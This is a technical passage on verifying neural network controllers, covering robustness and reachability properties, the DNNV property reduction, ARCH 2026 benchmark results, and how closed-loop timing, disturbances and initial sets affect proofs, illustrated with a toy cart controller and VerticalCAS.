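Neighbourhoods of data points can leave parts of the initial set unchecked. The network M agrees with the cart's controller except for a spike between 1.7 and 1.8. An engineer who checks M within a distance of 0.1 of the positions 1.5, 2 and 2.5 will find that the output is −1 throughout all three neighbourhoods, so M is robust at each data point. But the neighbourhoods cover only 40% of the initial set and miss the spike. With six inputs and three such points along each, the engineer would have to check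 729 neighbourhoods, which would cover only about 0.4% of the six-dimensional box.

The same distance can also be a large change in one input and a small change in another. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a controller whose inputs include a pitch angle between −0.93 and −0.07 and a horizontal position between 0.48 and 41.7. A distance of 0.1 is about 12% of the angle's range but only 0.2% of the position's, so they rescaled all the inputs to between 0 and 1 before training for robustness. A physical specification avoids the problem because it sets separate limits for each quantity.

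The output set also comes from a different source. In most robustness properties it depends on the network's own answer at x̂, so it changes whenever engineers retrain the network. In the example that Shriver and colleagues give for their tool DNNV, every nearby image must get the class that the network gives to the reference image. Other definitions use the correct label instead. Casadio and colleagues argue against using the correct label where the definition allows a choice, because it penalises a network that is robust but wrong and so mixes robustness with accuracy. Their argument makes sense for measuring robustness, but an engineer who needs a safe controller has to exclude consistently wrong answers too. That requires a standard that stays the same when the network changes, such as a speed limit or a required advisory.

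A robustness violation is a pair of nearby inputs that the network treats differently. The pair does not show which output is wrong, and sometimes neither is. Casadio and colleagues mention "uncertain" images, for which a small change ideally should change the class. Controllers have many such inputs. For example, a collision-avoidance system has to switch from left turns to right turns somewhere, so a reference input close enough to the switch will violate robustness however good the network is.

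A reachability counterexample is a single input whose output breaks the stated requirement. The requirement may be wrong, as Katz and colleagues concluded for property 2 of ACAS Xu, but it is clear which output violates it.

### Neither property implies the other

Consider this requirement for the cart:

x ∈ [1, 2.5] ⇒ u ∈ [−1, −0.5]

When the cart is well to the right of its target, the controller must drive it left at half to full speed. The controller N satisfies this requirement because its output is −1 on the whole interval.

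If we replace N with a controller that always outputs +1, the new controller is robust around every reference input, for every ε and even with δ = 0, because its output does not depend on its input. But it violates the requirement at every position in [1, 2.5] and drives the cart away from its target at full speed.

For the opposite case, take a controller that jumps from full speed to half speed near x = 2. A ReLU network has no true jumps, but it can have a very steep ramp:

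J(x) = −1 + 50 ReLU(x − 2) − 50 ReLU(x − 2.01)

J outputs −1 up to x = 2, rises to −0.5 at x = 2.01 and stays there. Every output on [1, 2.5] lies in [−1, −0.5], so J satisfies the requirement. But J(2) and J(2.01) differ by 0.5, so J fails a robustness bound of δ = 0.1 around x̂ = 2 for every ε above 0.002. Such a controller may be undesirable, for instance if the position sensor is noisy, but the requirement permits both speeds.

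Robustness can still help to prove reachability when it is combined with a check of the reference output. If the output at x̂ lies in Y with a margin of at least δ on every side, and no nearby input changes it by more than δ, then every nearby output is in Y too. Huang and colleagues give the corresponding interval for a Lipschitz bound:

[N(x̂) − L d, N(x̂) + L d]

For the cart, L = 1 is valid everywhere. With x̂ = 2 and d = 0.5, the interval is [−1.5, −0.5]. One evaluation of the network therefore proves that N(x) ≤ 0 throughout the initial set. The controller that always outputs +1 fails this test because its reference output is positive.

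The same bound cannot prove that u stays in [−1, −0.5]. The true output is −1, on the edge of the permitted set, so with L = 1 the interval extends below −1 however small d is. Even if the tool splits the input set, the result stays "unknown" until it uses a tighter bound, such as L = 0 where the output is constant.

### Turning a reachability property into robustness problems

Many algorithms, called adversarial attacks, search for adversarial examples. A simple one, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the network's error depends on each input and moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps, returning to the permitted neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it. These attacks are fast even on large networks, but they search only for a change of class.

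Shriver and colleagues apply adversarial attacks to properties other than robustness. They add layers before and after the network so that a counterexample to the original property becomes a change of class in the extended network. The reduction works for any property whose input and output constraints describe polytopes or unions of polytopes.

For example, DroNet, the drone network from the previous section, must keep its steering angle S between −5 and 5 degrees whenever the collision probability P is at most 0.1.

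1. Negate the property and separate the alternatives, which for DroNet gives the two search problems already described. The remaining steps follow the one with P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5.
2. Write every constraint with "≤". The condition S < −5 becomes S ≤ c, where c is the largest number below −5 that the computer can represent. This tiny shift keeps a permitted output exactly on the limit from counting as a counterexample. It relies on computer arithmetic, because there is no largest real number below −5.
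3. Add a layer before the network that stretches the unit cube, in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, onto the box of permitted inputs. For an input between a and b, the layer computes x = a + (b − a)z. DroNet's pixel values already run from 0 to 1, so here the layer changes nothing.
4. Carry a copy of the inputs to the end of the network, in case a constraint involves them.
5. Add a layer after the network with one ReLU unit per constraint. Each unit is 0 if its constraint holds and positive otherwise. Apart from the tiny shift in step 2, the units here are ReLU(P − 0.1) and ReLU(S + 5).
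6. Add two final outputs. Output 0 is the sum of these units, and output 1 is always zero.

The new property holds if output 0 exceeds output 1 for every input in the unit cube. Three possible outputs of DroNet illustrate this.

| P | S | ReLU(P − 0.1) | ReLU(S + 5) | Output 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2° | 0 | 3 | 3 | No violation: the angle is small |
| 0.30 | −8° | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No violation: the limit does not apply |
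| 0.05 | −8° | 0 | 0 | 0 | Violation |

Output 0 is never negative, so a violation is a tie at zero. The sum also measures how far an image is from being a counterexample, so an attack can try to reduce it step by step.

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the new ones hold, so the reduction works for verifiers as well as attacks. It can also produce reachability properties. According to *Property Reduction* in the documentation for the tool DNNV, only the last step changes, so that output 0 must be greater than 0.

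The controller that always outputs +1 shows that this does not make the two kinds of property equivalent in meaning. One of its two search problems looks for an output above −0.5, so the added unit is ReLU(−0.5 − u), again apart from the tiny shift. At u = 1 this is ReLU(−1.5) = 0, which is a violation. The violation occurs for every input, so the extended network gives the same class everywhere and would pass a test that only compared nearby inputs with each other. It fails because the reduction requires class 0 specifically. The added layers and the required class still encode the engineer's requirement.

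### How well the attacks worked

To test the reduction, Shriver and colleagues ran five adversarial attacks and one fuzzer, a program that tries randomly generated inputs. They compared these with the verifiers Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify, and limited each run to one hour. The table gives, for each group of tools, the number of problems for which at least one tool found a violation.

| Networks | Problems | Verifiers | Attacks and fuzzer |
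|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, two networks that steer a car | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Two classifiers of handwritten digits | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The verifiers found no violations on DroNet because they did not support its structure. They did best on the small ACAS Xu networks, although the attacks and the fuzzer found three violations there that the verifiers missed. The fuzzer was the most successful of the six search methods on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but found no violations for DAVE, which has 30,000. Across all benchmarks and search methods, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. Network size had little effect on search time. The median was 20.2 seconds for the smaller DAVE network and 20.7 seconds for the larger one, which has eight times as many units.

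These figures show that attacks are good at refuting reachability properties, though if an attack fails, the verdict is still "unknown". The DroNet result is also little evidence of how the drone behaves in flight, because its properties covered every possible 200-by-200-pixel image, including random noise that no camera would record.

The reduction could express the properties in 16 of the 17 existing benchmarks. The exception was an adaptive cruise control system, whose property concerns the loop's behaviour over time. Shriver and colleagues suggest that unrolling several time steps of the loop into one long network might allow the reduction to express such properties.

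### Training for robustness and proofs about the loop

Robustness can make a closed-loop property much easier to prove, although it does not establish the property by itself. Sasaki and colleagues describe the navigation task in the 2026 ARCH competition, which was designed to test how the training method affects verification. A robot starts with each coordinate between 2.9 and 3.1. For 6 seconds it must avoid a square obstacle where both coordinates are between 1 and 2, and at the end of that time it must be in a goal square around the origin.

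The task has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. Engineers trained the standard controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from individual states. For the robust controller, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and used the whole set to adjust the weights.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
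| CORA | verified in 411.6 s | verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified in 134.9 s, 640 subsets | verified in 22.5 s, 25 subsets |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | verified in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | verified in 32.6 s, 225 subsets |

The subsets are pieces of the initial set that a tool analyses separately to keep its over-approximations small. CORA also had to split the initial set to verify the standard controller. The immrax result is for a slightly different loop, in which the controller acts continuously instead of every 0.2 seconds.

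The difference probably arises because errors build up over the loop's 30 control steps, each of which starts from the over-approximation produced by the previous one. If the computed set grows by 10% per step, it ends up 17 times as wide, whereas 20% growth makes it 237 times as wide. A controller that responds mildly to small changes in the state can limit this growth. But CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both controllers, so the standard one also meets the requirement. In this task, robust training made the proof easier but did not make the controller any safer as measured by that requirement.

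The double pendulum benchmark in the same competition has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, but they had to meet different specifications, so their results are not directly comparable. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the less robust controller, while CORA left it undecided. All three tools falsified the more robust one.

| | Less robust controller | More robust controller |
|---|---|---|
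| Permitted range for both angles and both angular velocities | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Horizon | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| Control interval | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |

All four quantities start between 1 and 1.3. They can therefore start as little as 0.2 below the more robust controller's upper limit, but always start at least 0.7 below the less robust controller's. CROWN-Reach found its counterexample by starting all four at 1.3. The verdicts do not show which controller is better. Determining that would require checking both against the same specification, with the same control interval.

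The drone study by Kessler and colleagues is more cautious about robust training. Their drone is a small glider modelled on a winged seed, and its controller shifts the centre of mass to follow a straight descending path. They trained versions of the controller for Lipschitz robustness, then checked the network alone with Marabou and the closed loop with CORA. The training improved both performance and robustness, but they describe the benefits as limited in scope and usefulness. One obstacle was the drone's flight dynamics, which a smoother controller does not simplify. For any reasonably large initial set, the computed reachable set tended to grow exponentially after relatively few steps, so they had to divide the initial set into smaller pieces.

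An engineer can also train a network directly for a particular reachability property. The method of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues turns the property into a score that is negative exactly when an output violates it. For the cart's requirement u ∈ [−1, −0.5], the score is the smaller of u + 1 and −0.5 − u, which is −1.5 for the controller that always outputs +1. Their tool searches for inputs with a negative score, retrains the network with a penalty for those inputs and repeats the search. Once the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks for any it missed. On ACAS Xu and two image-classification benchmarks, the tool was more successful than comparable methods at producing networks that met their specifications. The guarantee covers only the network, so the closed loop still needs its own proof.

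## Specifying the closed loop: plant, timing, initial states and disturbances

A proof about a closed loop applies only to the loop as specified. A full specification includes the state equation, the controller, the control period, the initial set, the disturbance set and the horizon. A disturbance is any influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's reaction. The disturbance set contains every value the disturbance may take.

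### The definition and the reachable sets

Akinwande and colleagues put these parts in a tuple, along with the numbers of state variables and actions, a goal set and an unsafe set. For the cart, the six parts are as follows.

| Part | Symbol in the tuple | Value for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| State equation | F and B | dx/dt = u, so F = 0 and B = 1 |
| Controller | u | N |
| Control period | δ | 0.5 s |
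| Initial set | I | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Disturbance set | E | {0} |
| Horizon | T | 4 steps, or 2 s |

From a state x, the loop can reach any of these states one step later:

next(x) = {x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ : ε ∈ E}

The reachable sets are defined recursively. X₀ is the initial set, and X_{k+1} contains every state in next(x) for every x in X_k. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) uses the same recursion for linear plants.

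The cart has no disturbance, so E contains the single value 0. If the engineer enters the empty set instead, next(x) and every reachable set after X₀ are empty. A tool would then vacuously verify almost any property, as it would with an empty input set.

The cart's sets are easy to calculate exactly from the two ends of each interval, because a cart further to the right at one reading is still further to the right at the next. From X₀ = [1.5, 2.5], both ends move left at full speed for two steps, giving X₁ = [1, 2] and X₂ = [0.5, 1.5]. The left end is now inside the zone where the controller slows down, so it moves from 0.5 to 0.25 while the right end moves from 1.5 to 1, giving X₃ = [0.25, 1]. In the last step both ends halve, giving X₄ = [0.125, 0.5].

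These sets describe the cart only at the readings. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, define two kinds of reachable set for continuous time. The set R(t) contains every state the loop can be in at the instant t, given some permitted start. The set for an interval collects these over all its instants:

R([t₁, t₂]) = union of R(t) for all t from t₁ to t₂

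| Reading k | Time (s) | Reachable at the reading | Reachable from this reading to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [1.5, 2.5] | [1, 2.5] |
| 1 | 0.5 | [1, 2] | [0.5, 2] |
| 2 | 1.0 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.25, 1.5] |
| 3 | 1.5 | [0.25, 1] | [0.125, 1] |
| 4 | 2.0 | [0.125, 0.5] | |

Over the whole 2 seconds the cart can be anywhere in [0.125, 2.5], and it stays clear of the wall at −0.25.

Both kinds of set already appear in work from 2018. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) defines a reachable set "over time interval [0, k]" as the union of the sets at steps 0 through k. The word "interval" can mislead here, because the plant is defined only at whole steps and the union contains nothing from between them. Xiang and Johnson add a second set to the definition, for the reference inputs that set the controller's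 target. One such input is a cruise control's set speed, and a proof for one set speed does not cover another.

### What belongs in the state

The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. For a collision-avoidance system, this includes the previous advisory, because it determines which network runs next. Clavière and colleagues therefore define the state of the loop as the plant's state paired with the current command. Without the command, two encounters with the same geometry would have the same state in the model, even though they could develop differently.

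Engineers also have to decide how quickly the modeled plant responds to commands. The cart's velocity changes the moment a new command arrives, which is impossible for a real cart. Clavière and colleagues make the same assumption for an aircraft's turn rate and call it common but not quite realistic. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car's acceleration instead approaches the commanded value gradually, covering only about 18% of the gap in one control period of 0.1 s. Modeling this lag adds a state variable and makes the proof harder. Leaving it out is reasonable when the lag is much shorter than the control period.

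The controller may include more than the network. In Sasaki and colleagues' unicycle benchmark, which models a small wheeled vehicle, the loop subtracts 20 from each network output before using it as a command. Omitting this step gives the vehicle a very large constant acceleration, which a single simulated run reveals, but a smaller missing offset is harder to notice.

### Differential equation or step formula

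A state equation can be a differential equation or a formula that gives the state one time step later. Step formulas are simpler to analyse, and Akinwande and colleagues use one to treat several steps of the loop as one large computation. Their formula is a forward Euler step, which assumes that the rate of change stays at its initial value throughout the step. Sasaki and colleagues also use forward Euler to derive the discrete-time versions of their benchmarks.

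This is exact for the cart but not for a pendulum, because the new angle in an Euler step depends only on the old angle and the old angular velocity. The motor's torque changes the angular velocity immediately but affects the angle only from the next step.

Shorter steps would reduce the error, but in the tuple of Akinwande and colleagues δ is also the control period. Halving it makes the controller act twice as often, which changes the loop. Their formula also requires the action to enter through a fixed matrix B. The cart-pole benchmark does not fit this form directly, because the action's effect on the pole depends on the pole's angle.

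The simplest way to find an integration error is to simulate the differential equation accurately from a few initial states, using the controller's real timing, and compare the results with the states the step formula gives. If the simulated states fall outside the computed reachable sets, the proof does not apply to the plant that the differential equation describes.

### When the controller acts

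Some tools let the network act continuously, updating the command at every instant. This simplifies the analysis and is a fair approximation if the plant's state changes little between readings. Sample-and-hold is closer to how digital controllers work. The choice can reverse the verification result, as it does for one benchmark in the 2026 ARCH competition.

The benchmark is a single pendulum that a motor has to push towards the upright position. Its angle from upright starts between 1 and 1.175 radians, and its angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 s to 1 s, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this property under sample-and-hold, where the control input stays constant during each 0.05 s control period. immrax supports only continuous feedback, and the same network violates the property under that scheme. A simulated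 run from the largest permitted initial angle and angular velocity does not get below 1 radian by 0.5 s.

The cart also does worse when its controller has fresher information. Starting from position 1, it moves to 0.5 after half a second and 0.25 after one second under sample-and-hold. With continuous feedback its position is e^(−t), which is 0.61 after half a second and 0.37 after one second. The held command is stronger because it was computed from an earlier position, further from the target. The cart would therefore meet a requirement to be within 0.3 of the target after one second only under sample-and-hold. A similar effect may explain the pendulum's behavior.

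A system can also be safe with continuous feedback but unsafe with sampled control. With continuous feedback, the cart never passes 0, wherever it starts. With a control period of 1.5 s, a cart that starts at 2.5 reaches 1 by the next reading. The controller then commands full speed for another 1.5 s, and the cart passes the wall at 0 and reaches −0.5. A proof for one kind of timing therefore gives no guarantee for the other.

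Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control, where a network steers the rotation of a rigid body, as another benchmark on which the timing changed the outcome. However, they list the immrax result as falsified in the table but write in the text that immrax verified the benchmark.

The network's computation time also matters. The usual sample-and-hold model applies each command at the instant of the reading it was computed from. Clavière and colleagues instead assume that the controller takes up to one full period to process a reading, and that the plant receives the new command at the next reading. Their model therefore needs an initial command as well as an initial state.

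For the cart, this delay is enough to cause a collision. If it starts at 1.5, already moving left at full speed, its positions at the readings are 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.25, and the last is on the edge of the wall. The controller does slow the cart, but at 0.5 it still applies the command it computed at 1. Every other start in [1.5, 2.5] leads to the same position, −0.25. Readers of a claimed proof should therefore look for the delay as well as the period. If the paper mentions no delay, the proof probably assumes none.

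### Between the readings

Checking states only at the readings takes less computation, and it is the only check possible with a step formula, but it can miss forbidden states between readings. Suppose the positions from 1.2 to 1.3 are forbidden because another track crosses the rail there, and the cart starts at 1.5. It enters the forbidden band after 0.2 s and leaves it after 0.3 s, but the readings show only the positions 1.5 and 1. The set of all positions the cart passes through between the two readings is [1, 1.5], which contains the band.

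With the full initial set [1.5, 2.5], a check at the readings would find the problem, because X₁ = [1, 2] contains the band. A cart that starts at 1.75 happens to be at 1.25 at the next reading. So a wide initial set can make such a check look more reliable than it is.

The same problem arises with aircraft. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier safety proof for ACAS Xu because it covered only separate instants. In their version of the problem, the aircraft with the system (the ownship) flies at 700 feet per second, the intruder flies at 600, and the controller acts once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on get 1300 feet closer each second. The collision zone is a circle 1000 feet across, so an intruder could fly through it between two readings.

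A simulation with many points per control period will often reveal an entry into the unsafe set that readings alone would miss. To rule out such an entry, the tool must compute the reachable set over each whole period, unless the engineer enlarges the unsafe set by the furthest the plant can travel in one period. The reachable set at the times of the readings can then be enough.

### Choosing the initial set

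The initial states are best defined by the event that hands control to the network. For Clavière and colleagues, this is when the ownship's sensors first detect the intruder. The intruder is then on a circle around the ownship, with a radius equal to the sensor range, set at 8000 feet, and is heading into the circle. The command in force is "clear of conflict". For simplicity, both aircraft fly at fixed speeds and at the same altitude, so the result does not cover other speeds.

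The permitted headings depend on where the intruder is on the circle, so this set is not a box. A single box around the circle would also contain its centre, where the two aircraft have already collided, so no proof could succeed. The engineer has to cover the circle with many small boxes.

The time horizon should be long enough for every encounter that starts in the initial set. Clavière and colleagues expect every encounter to end within 20 s, when the intruder leaves sensor range, but this is too short for some of their initial states. An intruder that starts directly to one side of the ownship and flies almost parallel to it, angled 0.2 radians towards it, would stay in range for about 71 s if neither aircraft turned, so a 20 s proof would cover less than a third of that encounter.

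In one example from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) avoid choosing a set of initial states by starting from every possible state. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. They divided all positions and velocities into 341,523 cells and proved that the car reaches the top from any of them. This works with two state variables, but the number of cells grows quickly as variables are added.

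Three results from the 2026 competition were proved only by shrinking the initial set after a proof for the larger set failed.

| Benchmark | Tool | Initial set in the proof | Share of the full set's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | CORA | 40% of the range in each of 4 variables | 2.6% |
| Docking spacecraft | JuliaReach | 50% of the range in each of 2 velocities | 25% |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | 1% of the range in each of 6 variables | one part in a trillion |

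A proof for a smaller initial set can be a useful first result, but the excluded states may be the dangerous ones. The docking spacecraft's speed limit is lowest close to the target. At the nearest corner of the full initial set, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the highest initial speed allowed is 0.396 m/s. In the smaller set, the highest initial speed is 0.198 m/s. JuliaReach proved the property only for the smaller set, where the margin is large, and did not cover the starts closest to the limit.

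The quadrotor's initial set was small because of a limitation of the tool. CORA verified the full initial set in 33 s, and CROWN-Reach verified it in just under an hour after dividing it into 1024 pieces.

If the initial set is too small, the proof gives no warning, and the error shows up later, when logs of real runs contain starting states outside the set. Making the set too large is safer, but the tool may then return a counterexample that starts from a state the plant can never be in, which wastes time.

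### Disturbances

With a disturbance, one initial state can lead to many trajectories, and a safety property has to hold for all of them. Suppose the cart's equation is dx/dt = u + w, where w is an unknown push between −0.1 and 0.1. Each step then adds at most 0.05 of uncertainty on either side. After four steps, the reachable set is about [0.03, 0.7], compared with [0.125, 0.5] without the disturbance.

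The controller keeps correcting the position, so the error stays bounded. In the long run the push can hold the cart at most 0.1 to the left of its target, well short of the wall. Pushes of up to 0.25 are safe, but a steady push of 0.3 eventually drives the cart into the wall. Calculating the largest safe disturbance is often more useful than proving a property for one assumed disturbance, because it shows how far the actual disturbance can exceed the assumed one before the guarantee fails.

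Julian and Kochenderfer calculated a disturbance limit for the car in the valley, where the disturbance changes the engine's push. They proved that the car reaches the top with disturbances of up to 25% of full power. They also ran 10,000 simulations in which the disturbance always opposed the engine, and the car still reached the top whenever the disturbance was below 50%. They attribute the gap at least partly to over-approximation. The true limit could be anywhere between the two figures, since a disturbance that always opposes the engine is not necessarily the most harmful one. When the disturbances were purely random, their size did not affect the longest time the car needed, so random tests would not have revealed the limit.

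A disturbance set also needs a rule for how w may change over time. Akinwande and colleagues allow a new value at every step, as do Everett and colleagues, who also add a second set for measurement errors. The unicycle benchmark includes a small disturbance in the acceleration, which JuliaReach treated as an unknown constant. This assumption suits a permanent fault, such as a miscalibrated motor, but is too lenient for wind because it leaves out every trajectory on which the wind's force changes.

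*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) assigns a probability to each way a pilot might respond, and so gives a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. This is useful when there is always some disturbance that could defeat the controller, but that disturbance is very unlikely. The result depends on the assigned probabilities, though, which are usually harder to justify than a maximum disturbance.

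Recorded data can refute any of these models. If a real run starts inside the initial set and later leaves the computed reachable sets, the disturbance set is too small or another part of the model is wrong.

### The VerticalCAS benchmark

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system, based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, that advises pilots to climb or descend. Julian and Kochenderfer introduced it, and Sasaki and colleagues use it as a closed-loop benchmark. Once a second, one of nine networks issues one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not descend" or "climb at least 1500 ft/min". The state consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the ownship's climb rate, the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.

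The disturbance is the pilot's choice of acceleration. In the benchmark, after an advisory to climb, the pilot can accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, until the climb rate complies with the advisory. In the original model, the pilot could choose any value from g/4 to g/3.

At the start the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at one of four rates. At each of the next ten steps the aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically, whatever the pilot chooses. With three choices per step, each starting state can have up to 59,049 sequences of choices.

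The organisers therefore allowed tools to fix the pilot's choice. The pilot always picks the middle acceleration under the "middle" strategy, and the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder under the "worst" strategy. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both strategies and agreed on every verdict. JuliaReach ran only the "middle" strategy and got the same results. The distances in this table follow from the update equations if the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the network advises a climb every second.

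| Initial climb rate | Middle: verdict | Middle: closest distance | Worst: verdict | Worst: closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | 109 ft | verified | 106 ft |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | 103 ft | falsified | 98 ft |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | 95 ft | falsified | 89 ft |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | 86 ft | falsified | 79 ft |

A falsified verdict also applies to the full benchmark, because a pilot is allowed to choose that way every time, but a verified verdict does not, because it covers only one of many possible sequences of choices. The full requirement therefore fails for the three faster descents. These runs don't settle whether it holds for the slowest one, and they give no result for rates in between, such as −21 ft/s.

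The "worst" strategy is greedy, so it considers only the harm it can do at the next step. But moving the plant slightly away from danger can do more harm later, if it puts the plant in a state where the controller responds badly. For example, suppose the cart starts at 2.14, with a control period of 1.2 s and a push of at most 0.05 in either direction. The greedy strategy always pushes towards the wall. The cart moves to 0.88, where the controller already slows it down, and then to −0.236, just short of the wall. If the first push is away from the wall instead, the cart is at 1 at the next reading. The controller still commands full speed there, and a push towards the wall then takes the cart to −0.26, where it collides.

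In VerticalCAS, a change of altitude can likewise change the next advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer found an example when they let the pilot react up to three seconds late. The ownship starts slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still climbing. Once the ownship is above the intruder, the system advises a climb, but the pilot now begins the descent advised earlier. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. A rule against reversing the advisory more than once restored the guarantee.

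Julian and Kochenderfer had proved that, with no delay, VerticalCAS prevents collisions under their limits on the pilot's acceleration. The proof fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2. The falsified verdicts in the table do not contradict this result, because the two requirements differ. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so Julian and Kochenderfer check the altitude when τ reaches 0. The benchmark starts at τ = 25 and checks the first ten steps. A violation therefore means that the ownship comes too close in altitude at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, when it may still have time to move away.

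### Misprints in the benchmark description

In the 2026 competition report, Sasaki and colleagues mistakenly give the VerticalCAS advisories in feet per second, as in "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer use feet per minute, as does *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), so the correct rate in this example is 1500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s.

This mistake would not show up in the verdicts. It affects only the test for whether the pilot already complies with the advisory. With the wrong limit, a pilot told to climb is never counted as complying and keeps accelerating, so the simulated ownship gets further from the intruder than a real one would, and the model looks safer than it should.

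The initial climb rates, by contrast, are in feet per second. If the rate of −28.5 were in feet per minute, the ownship would sink less than half a foot in a second, the first second of climbing would reverse its motion, and all four cases would be safe. Julian and Kochenderfer list the climb rate in feet per minute, but their update equation combines it with seconds and feet, so the rate has to be converted. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) uses feet per second for the climb rates in its version of VerticalCAS. An engineer who reuses one of these networks has to find out which unit its climb-rate input uses.

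The other error is in the sign of the τ update, which is printed as τ(k+1) = τ(k) + Δτ. The original equation has a minus sign, because τ is a countdown, and the accompanying text says that it decreases by one each second. With the plus sign, τ would rise from 25 to 35, and the network would respond to an encounter that seems less urgent over time. These values are still within the permitted range of 0 to 40, so a range check would not catch the error. CORA's plots show τ counting down, so at least that tool used the correct sign.

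The altitude update is correct as printed. It includes the term −0.5 ḧ₀ Δτ², which accounts for the ownship's vertical acceleration ḧ₀ during the step. A forward Euler step would drop this term, which amounts to 4 to 5 feet for each second of climbing. Under the middle strategy, the closest distance would then fall from 109 to 99 feet for the slowest descent and from 103 to 90 feet for the next slowest, so both verified cases would become violations.

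## Stating what must be reached, what must be avoided and for how long

After specifying the loop, the engineer has to define what it must do by choosing a set of states and a period of time. The engineer must also decide whether the requirement covers every trajectory or only some, and whether it applies at every moment or only at one.

### Avoid, reach and remain

Let x(t) be the state at time t on one trajectory, and let T be the horizon. Let A be an unsafe set, G a goal set, and S a set the plant should stay in.

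| Property | Definition | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | For every permitted trajectory and every t in [0, T], x(t) is outside A | Never at x ≤ −0.25 within 2 s |
| Reach | For every permitted trajectory there is a t in [0, T] with x(t) in G | In [0.75, 1.25] at some time within 2 s |
| Reach-avoid | The avoid and the reach property together | Both of the above |
| Remain | For every permitted trajectory and every t in [t₁, t₂], x(t) is in S | In [0, 1] from 1.5 s to 2 s |

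The cart meets all four. A remain property is an avoid property with a time window, since the plant must avoid everything outside S between t₁ and t₂.

A trajectory satisfies a reach property as soon as it touches the goal, even if it later leaves. The cart, for example, crosses the goal [0.75, 1.25] and is at 0.5 or less after 2 s. An engineer who wants the plant to arrive and stay has to add a remain property.

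Checking the plant only at the readings makes an avoid property easier to satisfy, because there are fewer moments at which it can fail. An avoid property proved this way may therefore not hold in continuous time. A reach property becomes harder to satisfy, because the plant must be in the goal at a reading, so a reach property proved this way also holds in continuous time. For example, a cart that starts at 1.5 passes through the goal [1.05, 1.1], but its positions at the readings are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which are all outside it.

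Reach-avoid properties also differ in whether the plant must stay safe after it reaches the goal. Akinwande and colleagues and Everett and colleagues require safety over the whole horizon. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) also defines a "bounded until", which requires safety only until the plant reaches the goal. Suppose that x ≤ 0.6 is unsafe and that someone lifts the cart off the rail once it reaches the goal, [0.75, 1.25]. Every cart reaches the goal before it reaches 0.6, so the "until" version holds. The whole-horizon version fails because a cart left on the rail always ends up at 0.5 or below.

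### "Reachability" as a wish and as a danger

Sasaki and colleagues use the term "reachability specification" for the requirement that the unicycle arrive in a small set around the origin within 10 s, wherever it starts. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) ask whether at least one initial state leads to a target state. The targets they have in mind are bad states, which the system should avoid.

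The labels in result tables can also mislead. The 2026 competition report lists the pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor instances as "reach", though the first two are remain properties and the third is at least partly one. It also describes the unicycle's target set as "proved to be reachable", which taken literally could mean only that at least one trajectory reaches it. To interpret such wording, a reader needs to know whether the claim covers every trajectory or only some, and whether the set is a goal or a hazard.

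Reach and avoid properties also need different counterexamples. A single run that ends in A refutes an avoid property, so the property is the exact negation of the claim that A is reachable. To refute a reach property, a tool has to find a run that stays outside G for the entire horizon, because a run that is outside G at one moment may still be inside it at another.

### One arrival time for all starts, or one for each

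In this example, the goal is [0.75, 1.25] and the cart's initial set is [1.5, 2.5]. The cart drives toward the goal at full speed, 0.5 per step, until it is at 1 or below.

- From a start in [1.5, 1.75], it is in [1, 1.25] at step 1.
- From a start in [1.75, 2.25], it is in [0.75, 1.25] at step 2.
- From a start in [2.25, 2.5], it is in [0.75, 1] at step 3.

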